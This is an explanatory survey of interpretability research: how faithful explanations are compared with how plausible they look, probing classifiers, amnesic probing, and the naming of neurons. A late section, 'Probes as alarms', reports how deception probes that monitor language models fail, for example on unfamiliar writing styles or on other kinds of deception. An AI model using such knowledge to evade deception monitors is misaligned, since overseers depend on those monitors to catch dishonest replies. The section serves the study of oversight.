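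People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility. So do comparisons with gold labels, the words or regions that human annotators have marked as the reasons for an answer. These labels record what a person would rely on, so a faithful explanation of a silly mistake will score badly against them. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences.

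Explanations can help people do a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary heat map, which colours the input text by importance. The map colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A user who accepts its answer when the coloured words look reasonable, and reverses it when only punctuation is coloured, will get all 100 right, even though the colouring had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A real system couldn't do quite this without knowing the correct answers in advance, but any tendency for explanations to look better when the model is right will help users in the same way, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

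That leaves only indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use and left the merits of those assumptions for later discussion.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. This is how Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial networks counted against attention. The assumption also supports measuring fidelity when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the small model gives the same answer as the model it explains.

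This assumption is safe in only one direction, because models that reason identically will predict identically, but models that predict identically may reason differently. If the lung shadow and the scanner mark had agreed in all 1,000 X-rays, a network that copied the shadow and one that copied the mark would have made the same predictions for different reasons. Even programs that agree on every possible input can compute their answers differently, as when one multiplies a number by four and another doubles it twice.

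Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation that changes greatly after a trivial change to the input is suspect. Kindermans and colleagues, for example, shifted every input by a constant and checked whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. Such a test can reveal a flaw in a method, but showing that the method is faithful would require checking a vast number of inputs. The assumption can also mislead, because a model can reach the same decision on similar inputs for different reasons. A lending model might refuse two similar applicants who both fall just short, one because of low income and the other because of high debt.

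Heat maps depend on the *linearity assumption*, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse it. The assumption fails whenever the parts work in combination. For example, if a network's output is on when exactly one of two units is on, neither unit has a separate contribution for a heat map to show.

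Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was *not* faithful, by finding a case where it broke down. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because an explanation is simpler than the model and so loses information, which means the two will diverge on some input. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked instead for degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. They did not offer a formula for these degrees and posed finding one as a challenge to the field.

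### Erasing the highlighted words

A heat map that marks some words as important implies that the output should change if those words disappear. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to class j, its own prediction for the full text x. Let r be the highlighted words and x \ r the text without them. Then

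comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation highlights "superb" and "moving". Without those two words, the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With only those two words, the probability is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone should nearly reproduce the original prediction.

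Highlighting the entire review would give a perfect sufficiency of 0 without showing which words mattered, so fair comparisons need highlights of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their scores over highlights containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also measured how well each method's ranking of words agreed with the words annotators marked, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The results for two of the seven sets of texts in their benchmark were as follows.

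| Source of the ranking | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Fact-checking: agreement with people | Fact-checking: comprehensiveness | Fact-checking: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
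| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with the annotators, but removing the words that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction more. Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, while LIME was more comprehensive on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues took this as further evidence that attention can be plausible without being faithful. On fact-checking, attention scored about the same as a random order on all three measures. Testing explanations by removing words favours LIME, because LIME chooses its words by hiding parts of the text in much the same way.

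Erasure scores can also miss words that matter when the linearity assumption fails. If a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent", and either is enough for a confident prediction, deleting "superb" alone will barely change the output. The comprehensiveness score for "superb" will then be close to zero even though the model uses the word.

A more general objection is that erased inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data. A model trained on whole reviews has not been trained on reviews with words missing, or on one reduced to "superb moving". When the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have relied on the missing words, or it may behave erratically on mangled text. The same problem arises when a grey rectangle covers one lung in an X-ray.

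One reply is to measure how much damage erasure alone does. Removing words from film reviews in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.187 for LIME, so the gaps in the text probably don't account for most of LIME's effect. The comparison is imperfect because random deletion mostly removes words such as "the", and losing these may disturb the model less than losing an adjective.

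Another reply is to retrain the model. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their own scores, which reuse the existing model, with a method by Hooker and colleagues (2019), who train a new model for each fraction of the input they remove. The new model has been trained on erased inputs, but it may have learned to do something different from the original. Suppose someone covers the scanner mark in all 1,000 X-rays and trains a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. The new network can use the shadow instead and match 950 of them. The mark would then appear to have mattered little, though the original network used nothing else.

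Models can also be trained on partial inputs from the start. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) built their own system from language models that had learned by filling in hidden words, and trained them further on texts with random parts highlighted. Inputs with parts erased are then much closer to the models' training data. However, this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

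### Highlights that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map is a heat map over an image, usually computed from gradients. Such a map cannot be a faithful account of a model if it would look the same for a different model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this principle and applied them to several popular kinds of saliency map, using networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing.

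For the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so its map should look quite different. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network they randomized. This method computes a gradient but discards the negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives crisp and attractive pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed the test.

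In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare this with assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

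Some methods fell in between, including one that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, so parts that had counted for a class might now count against it. But the outline of the bird in one of the test photographs remained visible even after several blocks of the network were random. The reason is easy to see with handwritten digits, where the background pixels have a value of 0. The product there is 0 whatever the gradient is, so the shape of the digit remains visible. Someone looking at the picture would think the network was attending to the digit, even though the shape came from the input.

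Adebayo and colleagues found that the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, and people who expect the classifier to have relied on the bird will find the outline convincing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed the experiments.

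Later work disputed how much the failures prove about particular methods. When an image contains only a digit on a black background, maps from a trained network and a random one may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the checks give no reason to prefer one of these methods to the other, but it does not challenge the principle that an explanation of a model should depend on the model.

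Passing the checks is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass both, since new weights would produce new noise. Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the randomisation check on its own image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The check supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on what the model learned.

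### Faithful highlights that mislead

One way to avoid these doubts is to build a model that can only use the highlighted words. In a *select-predict* system, a selector network picks out some words, and a predictor network makes the decision from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such systems as inherently faithful and measured only their agreement with people. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned in their first paper that claims of inherent interpretability need checking. In their second, they argued that these highlights can satisfy the usual definition of faithfulness and still give readers a false picture.

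Their example is a review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer found the film interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. A system wrongly classifies the review as negative and highlights "disappointed", the only word the predictor saw. But suppose the selector had learned from its training data to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to highlight the sort of words that people highlight. It would select a negative verdict because of "Iran", then pass on "disappointed" because it had learned that this word leads the predictor to that verdict. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would turn the verdict positive, but a reader who saw the highlight would conclude that the system had made an innocent mistake about one word.

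A selector can also signal its decision to the predictor through the positions of the words it highlights, for instance by highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. To test whether this was possible in three existing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict each system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one system, where guessing would give 50%. On news stories with four possible topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictors could have used the positions in this way, not that they did.

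Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to what readers assume about highlights. A reader may take a highlight for a summary of everything that informed the decision, made before the system reached it, or for evidence that the system gathered afterwards to support it. They call this *social attribution*, because people explain machines as they explain other people, by supposing that they have aims. A select-predict system does not guarantee that either reading is correct, since the selector may already have made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that an explanation correctly describe the causes of a decision and that the model behave as readers will suppose.

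Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, similarly distinguish evidence, such as an attention weight or a gradient, from its interpretation, a hypothesis about what that evidence does in the model. In the Iran case, the fact that the predictor saw only "disappointed" is sound evidence, but the claim that the word caused the verdict is a false interpretation. Faithfulness tests therefore need to test the interpretation, because readers act on it.

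Making highlights more plausible would not have helped, since "disappointed" is already the more plausible of the two words. Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose reversing the order. The predictor first makes a decision from the full text, the selector then finds words that support it, and a final step verifies that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. The highlight is now openly presented as evidence chosen after the decision, and the procedure doesn't reduce accuracy because the decision doesn't depend on the highlight. But verification is essentially a yes-or-no version of the sufficiency score. If "disappointed" alone also produces a negative verdict, a highlight that omits "Iran" can pass. Deleting each word in turn would show how much the decision depends on each.

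### Simplified explanations as idealisations

Critics of methods such as LIME call their output rationalisation, because LIME's weighted sum is not the calculation the network performs and sometimes gives a different answer from the network. They argue that people who rely on it only think they understand the model.

One defence of LIME, drawn from the philosophy of science, is to accept both facts but reject the conclusion. Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Learning the law still helps a student understand something about why the pressure in a sealed container of gas is higher when the gas is hot. Philosophers call such a deliberate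 falsehood an *idealisation*. On this defence, LIME's simplifications are idealisations too.

They have some of the same benefits. A person can follow a weighted sum, but not a network with billions of connections. Setting a quantity to zero can also show people what they may disregard. The gas law leaves out attraction between molecules because it makes little difference under ordinary conditions, and LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that made little difference to the label. An idealisation can also set aside real causes to isolate one of interest. Biologists have modelled why vampire bats share blood with unsuccessful hunters by assuming an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false for bats, but they make it easier to see how sharing benefits a bat when others share with it in return.

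This fits well with Jacovi and Goldberg's call for degrees of faithfulness, since understanding also comes in degrees. It is hard, though, to tell a useful idealisation from a plain error. "The output follows the shadow" names the wrong cause for the X-ray network's outputs, even though it is very simple and agrees with 95% of them, a rate that would be respectable for many scientific models. LIME tests changes to the input, so on an image with both a shadow and a mark it would attribute the output to the mark. Under the defence, an explanation must carry information about causes, so it can leave out most of the network's calculation but cannot get the cause wrong. If a bank tells an applicant that low income was the reason for a refusal, the model's decision must have depended on income.

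### Plausibility as a target

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *The XAI alignment problem* against training explanation methods to produce plausible explanations, though such training might be reasonable if people understand plausible explanations more easily. It is a position paper on explainable AI (XAI) and contains no new experiments.

The argument starts from two assumptions people make when another person explains a decision, that the explanation is truthful and that a sensible explanation usually accompanies a sound decision. The second assumption fails for a method trained to imitate human explanations, because its explanations look equally good when the model is wrong. Users who notice this lose trust in the system even where it deserves trust, and users who miss it accept the system's mistakes. A doctor who accepts those mistakes can do no better than the system alone, which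 defeats the purpose of the explanation.

Jin and colleagues also doubt that plausibility brings understanding. In their earlier study, neurosurgeons looked at heat maps from a model that graded brain tumours. The surgeons preferred maps that missed some important regions to maps that included irrelevant ones, which confused them. But even when a map highlights the tumour, the surgeon must still supply the reasoning, for example that the region shows enhancement (it appears brighter on the scan) and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. The surgeon already knows these steps, so the map seems clear without showing whether the model uses them. If the model used a real but unknown sign in the surrounding tissue, the surgeon would have no such steps to supply. Jin and colleagues prefer explanations that describe what is in the highlighted region in terms a doctor can follow, even when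 the content is unexpected.

Jin and colleagues do allow plausibility a role as an intermediate measure. They think an explanation's plausibility should correlate strongly with the quality of the decision, so that users can spot errors. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map would score perfectly on that correlation while having no connection to the model's reasoning. Jin and colleagues avoid endorsing it only because they separately require explanations to be truthful. Without that requirement, their standard would be a good one for warnings that tell users when to be careful, but not for explanations.

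The user study by Han and colleagues, which varied the highlighted region and the faithfulness score independently, gives an idea of how much plausibility affects trust in practice. Doctors and computer science students judged classifiers of chest X-rays and of male and female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students how to tell the butterflies' sexes apart, which made the students the experts for that task. They told everyone that each model was 97% accurate. Participants' recommendations ran from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table gives the average change in recommendation, and an asterisk marks changes that the paper counts as statistically significant.

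| Difference between the explanations | Butterflies: doctors (lay) | Butterflies: students (expert) | X-rays: students (lay) | X-rays: doctors (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rather than senseless region, high score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Sensible rather than senseless region, low score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| High rather than low score, sensible region | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
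| High rather than low score, senseless region | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The finding about experts is much firmer than the one about laypeople. Every test of whether experts favoured sensible regions was significant, including those in a third task where both groups had received teaching. Only one of the four tests of whether laypeople followed the score was significant, and none of those on X-rays was. The doctors were not wholly indifferent to faithfulness either. When the region made medical sense, a high score raised their recommendation by 0.82, with a p-value of 0.0026. That narrowly misses the threshold after correction for 36 tests, which is 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. (The paper prints 0.0001, but its asterisks fit the larger figure.)

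For the doctors, a sensible region added between 1.11 and 1.81 points, while a high faithfulness score added at most 0.82. The explanations were invented and the groups were small, so the exact figures may not hold for real software. But they suggest that a developer who wanted doctors to approve a model would gain more from making its explanations look right than from making them faithful.

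## Probes and the difference between information present and information used, 2016 to 2026

To find out what information a model's activations contain, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the activations correspond to the property. Much of the work on probes since 2016 has been about whether it shows anything more, such as that the model uses the information.

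### How a probe works

The researcher starts with text in which people have labelled the property, runs the model on it, and records the activation at one layer for every word. The model itself stays fixed. The probe learns from some of these pairs of activation and label, and the researcher tests it on the rest. For a yes-or-no property, a *linear* probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the activation, w and b are numbers that training adjusts, and σ, as before, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The list w defines a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. Other probes are small neural networks with hidden layers of their own.

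*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. An accuracy of 87.8%, for example, means little without a comparison. One baseline is the score from always guessing the most common label. Another is the score of a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which can be surprisingly high because even random layers preserve much of the information about the input.

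Some early studies took a probe's high accuracy as a sign of how the model did its task. Belinkov objects that the probe learns separately from the model, using recorded activations and not the model's output. A probe on the X-ray network's two hidden units would predict the lung shadow perfectly from h1, although the network's output does not depend on h1.

Showing that information about a property can be decoded from a model does not show that the model uses it. To say that the model *represents* the property is a further claim. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle get the property wrong. Harding imagines that the language model BERT judges "John danced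 waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the error by saying that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some activation can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun, and the later layers then treat the word as a verb.

The possibility of error matters because the other two conditions may not determine which property a unit represents. Unit h2 in the X-ray network drives the output and carries information about both the scanner mark and the shadow. On an image with only the mark, h2 is wrong if it represents the shadow but right if it represents the mark. On Harding's account, which of the two it represents depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the error condition and argues that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general, and so less useful as explanations.

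### Control tasks

An activation usually reveals which word the model is reading. A powerful probe can exploit this by memorising a part of speech for each word, without finding any grammar in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe could achieve this way by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so the probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The paper defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

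They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model. These are the results for its first layer, in percentages and percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 on the random ones. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

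Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random tags make an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best possible probe simply memorises each word's tag. They also argue that the most powerful probe available should be used to measure how much information an activation contains. That is reasonable for this purpose, but Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether a probe's success reflects the model or the probe's own learning.

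Control tasks can also detect other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

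### Decodable without being needed

High selectivity makes it more likely that the information comes from the model, but the model may still not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the judgement, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both kinds of model for tense. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for whether the object was.

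The probes did about equally well whether or not the property they tested for was useful in training. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, accuracy on tense was 82.8% when tense was useless in training and 82.9% when it was useful. The corresponding figures were 78.8% and 79.5% for the subject, and 75.5% and 76.1% for the object. Guessing would have given 50%.

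Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the models started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, still well above chance and about the same for both kinds of model.

They also made up an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, in which one string "follows" from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it in the network's activations considerably better than chance. Detection was harder in smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

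This is evidence against inferring use from decodability, but the two may still be related. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract.

### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing it should change the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test based on this idea. They first train a linear probe for the property. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation a with

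a′ = a − (a · u)u

which removes everything that lies along u, so the probe can no longer tell the activations apart. Since the information may survive in other directions, they train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. (A property with many labels loses several directions in each round.) Finally, they feed the altered activations into the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.

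Any large change to an activation may harm the model, so the effect of removing a property is compared with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A further check is to give the correct labels back to the model and retrain the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the harm.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicts words. In the experiment below, the input included each word BERT had to predict, and BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%. All figures are percentages.

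| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
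| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase from BERT's representations far more accurately than chance, but BERT predicts words just as well after that information is removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's predictions much more than removing information at random.

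Probe accuracy and importance for word prediction were almost uncorrelated across the six properties. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.085 (the paper prints 8.5, apparently multiplied by 100), with a p-value of 0.871. With only six properties, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses that information, but it is only weak evidence that accuracy and use are unrelated in general.

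Elazar and colleagues then hid the word that BERT had to predict. Removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence, BERT predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and". Probes could read parts of speech accurately in the last layers, but removing the information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. A researcher who used probe accuracy to locate the processing would have overlooked layer 3.

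### What removal takes with it

A fall in performance is evidence of use only if the procedure removes the property and little else. This is doubtful for grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, but removing 738 random directions damaged performance almost as much. Giving the labels back raised accuracy to only 73.8%, which they took as a sign that unrelated information had also been removed.

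A probe for one property can also pick up another, so removing the probe's direction can damage information the model uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a classifier that predicts people's professions without using their gender. To put numbers on their example, suppose each activation consists of a profession number p, which is 1 or −1, and a gender number g, which is 3 or −3. The classifier uses only the sign of p. A probe that uses the sign of p + g always gets the gender right, because g is larger in magnitude. But removing the probe's direction replaces p with (p − g)/2. If p is 1 and g is 3, the new value is −1, and the classifier gets the profession wrong.

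If p and g have the same sign in 80 out of 100 people, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 20%. Amnesic probing would then wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on gender. Restoring the gender labels would not expose the mistake, because a retrained layer could compute p from (p − g)/2 and g. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss this kind of damage.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a better probe may still read more than g, even when g alone identifies every gender correctly. Their proof concerns probes trained to find the widest gap between two groups. If profession helps to separate the cases closest to the boundary, using it widens the gap, so the probe gives it some weight. They also prove that enough rounds of removal can destroy all the information in the activations.

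More precise removal helps considerably. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments and compared the original procedure with mean projection, which finds one direction for each label by comparing the average activation for that label with the average for all the others. The experiments measured BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was again 94.1% before removal.

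| Property | Original procedure | Random removal, same number of directions | Mean projection | Random removal, same number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original procedure, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that BERT used those two properties. Mean projection removed far fewer directions (41 instead of 779 for grammatical relations), and its random control did almost no harm. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers its accuracy by about 15 points instead of 85. With LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, accuracy fell by 7 points.

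These methods still can't separate properties that are correlated in the data. If gender is correlated with profession, the difference between the average activations for men and women will also reflect profession, and mean projection will remove some of both. Amnesic probing gives better evidence of use than probe accuracy does, provided researchers also check which other properties it removed.

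### Probes as alarms

These objections all apply to probes used as explanations, but someone who only wants a warning may not need an explanation. If a probe reliably separates deceptive replies from honest ones, an operator can act on its score without knowing whether the model uses the direction it reads, even if that direction only tracks something that accompanies deception. The operator can test the probe by counting its misses and false alarms on labelled cases, which doesn't require intervening on the model or having a theory of how it works. A linear probe also takes very little extra compute to run, since the model has already computed the activations.

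This fits a wider movement that Joshi and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work towards measurable goals instead of trying to explain the model. Joshi and colleagues don't reject it, but argue that causal analysis is still needed to determine when success on such a goal will carry over to new conditions. For example, unit h1 in the X-ray network might be good enough for an alarm at the first hospital, but not at the one that assigns portable scanners at random.

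*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a typical way to build a deception probe. The model processes factual statements while instructed to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The researchers train a linear probe at each layer to tell the two conditions apart, and keep the layer that works best on a separate set of examples. They score a reply by averaging the probe's scores over all the tokens in the reply.

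Deception probes can do extremely well on data like their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Sachin Kumar, 2026) tested them on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. When the models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give false answers, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance.

The probes then failed when the models wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as that of a pirate or a poet. For the largest model, performance fell to chance. Adding four styles to the training data brought the average back to 0.983 on four other styles that the probe had not seen. The failure therefore came largely from narrow training data, which an operator can fix if they know what variety to expect.

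Sachin Kumar also tested the probes on other kinds of deception, which were harder to detect: role-play that required deceit, and answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. These are the AUROC scores for the largest model.

| Probe trained on | Factual lies | Deceptive role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
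| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is much worse than chance, because the probe usually ranks the honest answer as more deceptive. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception did not help on average.

It is also unclear what the successful probes detected. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions were correct, because the model had answered truthfully despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these answers just as highly as real lies. Sachin Kumar says the probes could be detecting an intention to deceive or just the instruction to lie. If they detect the instruction, they are of little use, since an operator can read it directly. The researchers asked for or set up the deception in all of these experiments, so we don't yet know whether the results apply to a model that deceives on its own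 initiative.

More recent tests address some of these weaknesses. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts an instructed reply as a lie only if the model gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right, which excludes the failed lies. It also tests each probe on kinds of lie absent from the probe's training data, such as denying knowledge of an answer when a user has stated a harmful purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. It finds that the probes differ mainly in their training data, and that some developers present what are effectively lie detectors as deception detectors. The difference matters because a person can deceive with true statements, and an actor can say false things without deceiving anyone.

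Passing such tests is evidence that a probe will work on further cases of the same kind. It does not show that the model represents deception itself, that removing the probe's direction would make the model honest, or that a reply with a low score is true.

A probe that reliably separates deceptive replies from honest ones may still be impractical as an alarm if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, which is roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.98. If 100 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, it will catch 90 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct. The probe may still be useful, because reviewers would have to read about 5,000 replies instead of 100,000. But it gives them only a score, so they would have to work out which of those replies were deceptive.

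## Names given to neurons and features, 2017 to 2026

With a probe, the researcher chooses a property and looks for it in the activations. To label a component, the researcher instead starts with the component, collects the inputs that activate it most, and names it after what they have in common. A unit that is most active on pictures of lamps becomes a "lamp detector". This evidence shows only when the unit was active, although the name sounds like a description of the unit's job.

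### Scoring the overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this practice into a measurement. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. They also assembled a large collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel, and scenes and textures image by image. For each unit, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged its grid to the size of the image, and marked the pixels above the threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels across all the images and L is the set that people labelled "lamp", the score is the intersection over union:

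IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

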